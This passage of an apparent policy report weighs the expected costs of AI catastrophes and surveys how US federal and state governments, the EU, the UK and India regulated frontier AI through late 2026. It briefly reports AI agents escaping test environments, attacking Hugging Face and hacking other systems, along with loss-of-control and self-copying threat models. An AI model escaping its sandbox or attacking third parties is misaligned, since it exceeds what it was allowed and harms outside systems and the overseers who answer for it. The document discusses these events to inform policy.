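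Gan doesn't say whether an 8 percent risk of losing control is acceptable. For γ = 2, Jones's figures put the highest acceptable risk of extinction at 4.9 percent if AI only speeds up growth, and at 29 percent if it also halves death rates. If losing control meant extinction, an 8 percent risk would be too high in the first case but acceptable in the second.

### When the worst cases dominate

The epidemic sum assumed that every epidemic would kill 100,000 people. Suppose instead that larger epidemics are possible, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic only five times less likely:

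| Deaths | Chance each year | Deaths in an average year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1 million | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 10 million | 0.048% | 4,800 |
| 100 million | 0.0096% | 9,600 |
| 1 billion | 0.0019% | 19,200 |

The total is 37,200 deaths a year, 31 times the original figure. More than half comes from the last row, so the total now depends mostly on an event that has about a 1 in 52,000 chance of happening each year and that nobody has any data on.

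The climate economist Martin Weitzman proved an extreme version of this in 2009, his "dismal theorem". When people have little data about the worst outcomes, they can't rule out very bad ones, so the probability they assign to an outcome falls slowly as its harm increases. If being left with almost nothing also counts as almost infinitely bad, the expected loss is infinite, and any finite cost of prevention looks worthwhile.

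William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probabilities of worse outcomes have to fall slowly enough, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as people approach having nothing. The second condition doesn't fit how people behave, since they accept small risks of death whenever they drive to work. An infinite answer would also be useless to a government, because it would justify unlimited spending to prevent asteroid strikes and every other conceivable disaster at once. Jones avoids the problem by treating extinction as a large but finite loss, equal to the value of the lives people would have lived. But the worst cases can still dominate the sum, as the table shows.

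### Whose probabilities?

Some catastrophes are missing from these sums because nobody has thought of them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance experts independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta. Detailed scenarios wouldn't necessarily make the estimates more alarming, because spelling out a vague fear can also make it look less likely.

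Experts disagree widely even about the dangers they have thought of. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a forecasting study in which the 75th-percentile estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate. Growiec and Prettner collected estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, which range from below 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades).

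Small differences in judgement can produce large gaps like these. Growiec and Prettner break the danger into four questions:

- Will AI that can do every job better than people arrive?
- Will it take over the important decisions?
- Will it have the wrong goals from the start?
- If not, will its goals go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct?

Someone who answers 50 percent to each question gets a total risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 19 percent. Someone who answers 30 percent to each gets 4.6 percent. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and no change in death rates, it would be better to stop AI at the first level of risk and to go ahead at the second.

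Governments can partly avoid this disagreement by working backwards from the cost of a measure to how much risk it would have to remove. The table does this for epidemics that kill 100,000 people, at $10 million per life:

| Yearly cost of the measure | Deaths it must prevent in an average year | Required cut in the yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 | 0.01 points |
| $1 billion | 100 | 0.1 points |
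| $300 billion | 30,000 | 30 points |

The surveyed experts thought AI might add 1.2 percentage points to the risk. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, a $100 million measure would justify its cost by removing a twelfth of the added risk, and a $1 billion measure by removing most of it. A $300 billion measure, about 1 percent of US output, could never pay for itself by preventing epidemics of this size. Its supporters would have to show that it also makes far larger disasters less likely.

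## How has the US federal government answered?

Since 2023, presidents and legislators have argued mostly about which AI harms are the federal government's responsibility and whether rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. They have rarely used sums like those above to justify AI measures.

### Biden's order and its repeal

In 2023, President Biden's staff collected voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies in two rounds. The White House (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order that listed a wide range of harms, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. But the order's main requirement for AI companies rested on national security alone. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest new models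 report their training plans and the results of their safety tests.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had complained in their platform that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Three days later, Trump made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. The complaint about innovation is a claim of government failure, but there was little evidence for it. The reporting duty affected only a few companies, and they released better models throughout 2024. Critics had more reason to worry about the rest of the order, because it gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, some of which could have led to heavier rules.

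Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still addressed security. It recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks and that federally funded laboratories buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. For workers, it proposed mainly research and training.

### Blocking state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the provision argued that 50 sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led that effort, objected that Congress hadn't yet passed its own protections for children and artists.

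The burden of following 50 sets of state rules is a good reason for Congress to write one federal set. But the 2025 proposal included no federal rules to replace the state ones, so its supporters also needed to show that most AI risks required no new rules for a decade.

In December 2025 Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states whose AI laws his officials considered onerous. He repeated the argument against having 50 sets of rules and said some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models. Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order* discusses the resulting split between Silicon Valley Republicans and the party's populists. Trump also asked his staff to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them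 to exempt child safety laws.

### The order Trump pulled

The debate inside the administration changed in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at finding software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that banks were alarmed and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting. At the end of the month the administration blocked Anthropic from expanding the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

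Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order. Under the May draft, developers could choose to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening. Semafor reported that they succeeded partly because officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office also wanted AI to advance faster. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

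Trump talked about China and jobs, saying that the United States was leading everybody and that the order "could have been a blocker" (Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026)). But a voluntary programme can't block a company that declines to take part, and a company that does take part can give officials access to the model while it finishes other work on it. In the worst case, if every developer delayed release by the full 90 days, the seven-month American lead in released models would shrink to about four months.

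Trump's worry would be more serious if companies didn't feel free to refuse. In A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the law firm suggests that even the later, weaker version might be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, were struck that an order which disclaimed any mandatory authority still couldn't survive a few calls. (Rozenshtein, a law professor on leave, works at Anthropic.)

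Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. On 2 June he signed a largely unchanged version that shortened the review period to a maximum of 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites "new national security considerations" as the reason for acting. These considerations are narrow, because the classified test that decides which models the programme covers measures only hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only in biology wouldn't qualify. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defences,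 and told prosecutors to prioritise using existing laws against people who hack with AI. The order expressly does not authorise anyone to require licences for new models.

Officials kept the resulting framework confidential. According to Fortune (2026), companies that work with openly downloadable models weren't sure whether they could submit them, and some feared that customers would switch to "government-approved" closed models. Sacks had feared that licences would favour the largest developers, but a secret voluntary programme could favour them too. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, and its allies asked Trump to publish the framework. Democrats were still asking for its release in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

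### "A strong and smart president"

On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two main reasons were AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that slowing down was worth the drawbacks and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Boak reported that Musk, who had lobbied against a voluntary order in May, now also wanted more oversight.

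Trump replied on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called the campaign against AI and data centres a conspiracy that pleased only China, and compared the industry to a golden goose. The AI boom had produced a large share of the economic growth in his second term. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also claimed the industry was already regulated.

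Trump accepted more of the case for intervention than his tone suggested. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so he evidently didn't think the company's own restraint was enough. He and Amodei disagreed about whether rules should bind whoever makes the decisions. A president can act faster than an agency that must follow procedures. But companies can't predict what he will do, and the next president may have worse judgement. Nor can any president stop a danger that a developer hasn't told him about, such as one from an unreleased internal model.

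### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk for xAI. Its four voluntary steps cover internal controls on models, enough authority for the staff who oversee them, independent outside audits, and a board committee to review the results. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

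Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He said he was relying on the companies because their leaders are "outstanding people" and because models are so complex that outsiders struggle to examine them. The second reason is a version of Hayek's argument about what officials can't know. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people after they misused the models (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

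The accord's reliance on outside auditors weakens the argument from complexity, because they would face the same difficulty. Catching criminals afterwards also does little about agents that attack without being told to. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack. A board committee might have helped if the warnings had reached it and the directors had been willing to delay a product.

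Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg called it a start. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, so the accord may have changed less than it appeared to.

### What Congress proposed

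Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). Members wrote more demanding proposals in 2026:

| Proposal | Harms it targets | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June) | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Large developers publish how they assess and manage these risks |
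| Senate "duty of care" talks (September) | Catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons | Developers design models to prevent them, and the government can block unsafe models |
| AI Safety Board bill (September) | Safety and security failures in frontier models | Developers give a federal board access 45 days before release |
| Cantwell framework (October) | Catastrophic risks and loss of control, with separate parts on children and workers | Models meet federal standards and undergo continuous testing |

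Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their 269-page draft two days after Trump signed the June order. Trahan said AI's threats to security, safety and jobs were growing by the day, and that the draft would address them "without smothering American innovation". The draft defines catastrophe so narrowly that even Japan's huge data breaches of 2026 might not count, because stolen data is neither an injury nor, in the ordinary sense, damaged property.

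The draft would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models. That is easier to reverse than the ten-year block the Senate rejected, and this time federal rules would replace some of the state ones. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the draft a "generational mistake" and argued that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

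The Senate talks went further, with majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussing a law that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the rules they discussed, the government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Court review would partly address the worry that officials could use safety powers as political weapons.

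By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties didn't yet agree on the bill. The senators disagreed about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). They were also short of time, since the House planned to meet for only one more week before the November elections. And Trump's opposition gave Republicans little reason to take a political risk on a bill he might veto.

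On the day of the accord, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for incidents that posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while competing with China.

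The June ban on Anthropic's models lends weight to Cruz's concern about concentrated authority. But judges can't test a model themselves, so they would still need evidence from a body like Warner's board. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies approaching record stock market listings would put safety ahead of their share price. Senator Hawley, a Republican, also supported testing, writing the same day that it should be mandatory before release for national security reasons (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

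Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her framework a week later. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, but she now wanted federal standards, outside audits and public disclosure of risks. Government specialists would test whether AI models could help with weapons, while private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators. Beyond security, the framework covers children's use of AI, worker training and automated decisions about people's lives. Cantwell left penalties for later negotiation (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

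Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress and objected that its evaluators wouldn't need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

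The court test would have made it harder to repeat the June ban. But "imminent" is a difficult standard for an unreleased model, because the harm depends on what future users do with it. The critics' suspicion is also understandable, since Anthropic would have been subject to the bill it was writing.

### Polls and the midterms

The Quinnipiac poll that found overwhelming support for safety guardrails didn't measure what people would give up for them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of respondents wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

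These polls show that most people don't share Trump's priorities, but they don't show support for a particular law. Boak reported that before the midterms many voters were worried about jobs, their children's education and data centres in their towns, which were not the harms discussed in the Senate talks. A ban on models that help with nuclear weapons would not address these concerns.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, so the result is weak evidence of a mandate for AI rules. But it does change who sets the agenda, because Cruz will lose control of the Senate Commerce Committee and Cantwell could return as chair.

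But Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Londono sees this as an opportunity for light-touch rules that both sides could accept. At the start of December 2026, the federal response to frontier AI's risks still consists mainly of a voluntary testing programme, a voluntary accord and existing law.

### Licences for chips but not for models

The same administration intervenes heavily in the AI industry by other means. It has ruled out licences for models but requires them for many exports of advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. It runs a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems (White House's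 *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025)). It has also used export and procurement powers against Anthropic.

Nobody in the administration has set out a theory of when intervention is justified, but its actions suggest that threats to national security count for much more than ordinary harms to consumers and workers. When Trump named the agencies that would catch misuse of AI, Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. In December 2025 the commission had cancelled its own order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews, and cited Trump's AI policy. One exception is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025 and which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

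Putting security first is partly defensible, because lawsuits work poorly against foreign attackers and pandemics, and losing work to a cheaper service isn't a market failure by itself. But fake reviews do cause a market failure, because shoppers can't tell which reviews are real. The two kinds of harm also overlap, since a ransomware attack on a hospital is a security threat that hurts patients.

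Trump said he pulled the May order to protect the American lead over China. Security alone doesn't explain that decision, because his security agencies would have used the order to examine dangerous models. Protecting the American lead also fits his opposition to state laws, but it is harder to reconcile with his decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but the sales also give those developers more computing power, which the November rule was meant to limit.

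If keeping the US lead in AI matters most, some binding rules on American developers would help. A Chinese company that stole a frontier model's weights could catch up in a day, so a single theft could shrink the lead more than a month of testing would. Trump's June order made it federal policy to protect American technology from theft by adversaries, but it didn't require AI developers to secure their models.

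## How have US states and other governments answered?

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so states have had to decide whether to regulate it. California, where most of the leading American developers are headquartered, has made that decision twice.

### California's veto and the law that followed

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, set up a state board to oversee them, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

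Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, supported intervention in principle. He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected to how the bill picked out dangerous models. It covered only the most expensive ones, although small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and the public might then feel safer than it was. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

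The point about settings applies well to privacy or discrimination, since a model that is harmless in a game can be harmful in a bank. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because the attacker chooses the setting.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has one of the flaws he had complained about. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the definition excludes small models, even dangerous ones. In the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. From 2027, state officials must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

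The flaw matters less in SB 53 because the law requires less and doesn't let officials block a model. A badly set threshold therefore creates some unnecessary paperwork but doesn't stop a harmless product. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow what they have published. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

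The legislators named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers. They said voluntary commitments weren't enough because, although the major developers already published safety frameworks, not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a test of marginal risk, since it excludes information that people can already get in much the same form without AI.

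*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) cites the lack of national AI standards as a reason for California to act. If Congress adopts standards at least as protective, Newsom wants the state to align its law with them. SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule.

Newsom also had an industry to protect. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the Office of the Governor of California, repeats the veto message's figure that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. Newsom calls this kind of success proof that a state can regulate and still let the industry thrive. But the companies were there before SB 53, so their presence isn't evidence of how the law will affect them.

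### How much evidence did California's experts want?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared between the two decisions. Newsom had requested it in the month of the veto. Its three leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former state supreme court judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes. They took no position on any bill.

The experts divided the harms into two groups, following the international report that Bengio led. There was clear evidence of scams, sexual deepfakes, bias and privacy violations, and growing but unclear evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control. The experts did not think governments had to wait for damage before acting on the second group. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

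This comparison is weaker than it seems. Physicists can calculate a bomb's power from well-tested theory, but there is no theory for predicting how much a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory, as the mistaken forecasts about the Active Site trial showed. The experts' recommendations were suitably modest for such evidence: published safety information, protection for whistleblowers, outside testing and a system for reporting harm. They added that existing agencies might be able to handle some of the reported problems without new powers over AI.

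Their best historical example of the need to act early was internet security. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a program to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had been warning about weak security since the 1970s, but officials responded to individual incidents and did not change the network's design. Once thousands of companies depended on the network, the flaws were very hard to remove.

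The case supports building in security early, but it less clearly supports regulating companies early. The US government paid for the early internet, so it could have asked for a safer design without passing a law. The experts also accept that the original design made the internet's benefits possible, and a stricter one might have slowed its growth.

They drew another lesson from tobacco that bears on the fight over federal preemption. When states tried to respond assertively to the harm from smoking, weaker federal regulation overrode them.

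When the final report came out in June 2025, the experts thought the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since their March draft. Much of it came from AI companies' own tests and from precautions those companies took because they couldn't rule out a danger. That evidence was enough to justify asking the companies for more information, but it would have been weak support for SB 1047's ban on releasing risky models.

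### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 to "limit critical harm" from frontier models (bill quoted in New York Law Journal, 2025). Here too, companies supplied much of the evidence for regulating them. In a press release on the New York State Senate website, the bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, linked to OpenAI's test results for o3 and to reports by OpenAI and Microsoft on misuse of their products.

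Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, saying the federal government "lags behind", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. But she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats California's finding about inconsistent voluntary reporting almost word for word. New York is stricter in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and makes them pay for a new state office that enforces the law.

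Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The audit and framework duties start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

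Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, argued that the harms were already real. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that he pointed to a mass shooting inspired by AI, an attack on a water utility that used AI, and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. Of these examples, only Mythos fits the law well. The Illinois General Assembly set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also do something specific, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. SB 315 doesn't address the serious problem of a person who commits a shooting after talking to a chatbot.

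TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. Scott Wisor, who helped shape the bill for the campaign group Secure AI, worries that a company with a poor safety framework could pass, because the auditor checks only whether the company followed it. Wisor's criticism seems stronger, because checking whether a company followed its own framework takes less judgement than deciding whether its model is safe.

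OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so a developer can hardly avoid their rules. OpenAI would have preferred a federal law but told the senators that matching state laws could set a national direction. Matching laws make the complaint about 50 different sets of rules much weaker, at least for frontier models and as long as the states keep copying one another.

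### Virginia and Colorado

Legislators in Virginia and Colorado focused on a different harm, algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat treats people unfairly because of their race, sex or age. Virginia's HB 2094 would have regulated AI used for such decisions. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, calling it "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" (quoted in Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*). He argued that many existing laws already protected consumers against discrimination and misuse of their data, and that the bill would hurt small firms without legal departments most.

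Complying with the AI bill that Virginia's governor vetoed would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million, according to Mondaq's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill*. That is less than $4 for each person in Virginia, so the cost alone doesn't show that the bill was a bad bargain. The case for the veto depends on the claim that existing law already did most of what the bill was meant to do.

That claim is most convincing here, because discrimination law already covers hiring software. But job applicants have to know about the discrimination to sue, and someone rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved, let alone how it treated other applicants.

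Colorado's second AI law is aimed at roughly this gap. The original AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but legislators repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement drops that duty and applies the state's ordinary anti-discrimination law instead (DLA Piper, 2026). It also gives consumers information and other rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

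A lawsuit against Colorado's original AI act probably sped up a retreat that the state had already begun. Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the act unconstitutionally made developers build the state's preferred viewpoints into their products, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side, according to LexBlog. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April, and legislators introduced a replacement bill four days later. But McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* notes that the new bill reflects the work of a group that Governor Jared Polis had convened the previous autumn. Polis had also backed the failed ten-year federal block on state AI laws. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from both industry and the federal government.

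Polis's office gave a more positive reason, that the bill would keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship" (MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026)). In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC complains that many industries are exempt and that individuals can't sue under the new law. The lack of a right to sue matters because an attorney general can pursue only a few cases. However, people can still sue under the older discrimination laws, and a notice may give them the information they need to start.

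### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, begins with 180 recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law. The first presents the Act as a trade measure as much as a safety measure, with a single set of rules that lets AI products move freely between member states while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the third, different national rules would fragment the market.

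The EU emphasizes trade partly because it can act only where its treaties allow, and they give it broad powers over the single market. This emphasis also changes the question of whether government should intervene at all, because without an EU law, each of the 27 member governments could still have written its own. American supporters of preemption make the same argument against state laws, but the EU replaced national rules with common ones.

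Most uses on the Act's high-risk list are there because they could threaten fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is listed because it can affect people's livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination. The list also includes systems meant to influence how people vote. The Act bans a few uses, including some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly for unrelated reasons.

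A third justification, systemic risk, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Recital 110 mentions major accidents, harm to democratic processes, easier access to weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves or escape human control. The recitals offer hardly any evidence for these dangers and refer instead to what "international approaches" have identified. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, carried out its impact assessment in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models. The EU therefore made binding law on catastrophic risks with less evidence than California's experts had when they recommended transparency.

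In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. It did not argue that the systems had proved safe. The amendment took effect in July 2026, The National Law Review reported. It moved the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

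Waiting for the standards is sensible, because companies can't follow a rule that hasn't been fully explained. But the delay also shows that the EU passed the law before it was ready to carry it out. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply in the meantime, so the delay will unintentionally test how well they work alone. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

The first serious test of those duties may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, after agents from both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

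It is unclear whether the Act applies to the escapes. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers think this covers them. The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the escapes may not count as such testing, even though they affected a real company. The Act defines it as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these attacks. If the lawyers are right, the EU has detailed rules for models on sale but few that cover an unreleased model that attacks third parties. It would have to write a new rule or rely on ordinary computer-crime law, which is hard to apply when no person meant to break in.

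### The United Kingdom

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government chose not to pass an AI law. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields, including safety, fairness and transparency. The medicines regulator would handle medical AI, for example, and the financial regulator AI in banks. Ministers feared that rigid new requirements would hold back innovation and go out of date. That October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asked how the government could write laws for something it didn't yet fully understand.

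Unlike most people who give that reason for waiting, Sunak funded work to find out, putting £100 million of government money into a taskforce on frontier models. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Its tests of Mythos Preview are among the best public evidence on AI and hacking.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. Hospitals, banks and criminals can all use the same general-purpose model, so no single regulator is responsible for it. The government also gave the institute no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. In February 2024 ministers wrote that every country would eventually need legislation, once it understood the risks better. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models when it took office that July, then put off its bill.

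By late 2026 the institute had given ministers much of the understanding they were waiting for, at least on cyberattacks. Ministers have responded to that year's attacks mostly by focusing on software and defence, which is reasonable because most of the attackers exploited old weaknesses. But this doesn't help a country that needs to examine a model when the developer refuses.

### India and Japan

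India's government published guidelines in November 2025 that recommend against a separate AI law for now, on the grounds that existing laws can deal with many of the risks. Impersonating someone with a deepfake, for instance, already breaks India's information technology and criminal laws. The guidelines favour innovation over restraint, all else being equal, and propose a national database of AI incidents to find out where the law falls short.

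India soon made an exception for deepfakes. In February 2026 it ordered online platforms to label AI-generated content and gave them three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful material. It did this by amending existing internet rules, which is consistent with the guidelines. Three hours is very little time to judge whether a political video is unlawful, so platforms that fear punishment will probably remove some lawful videos.

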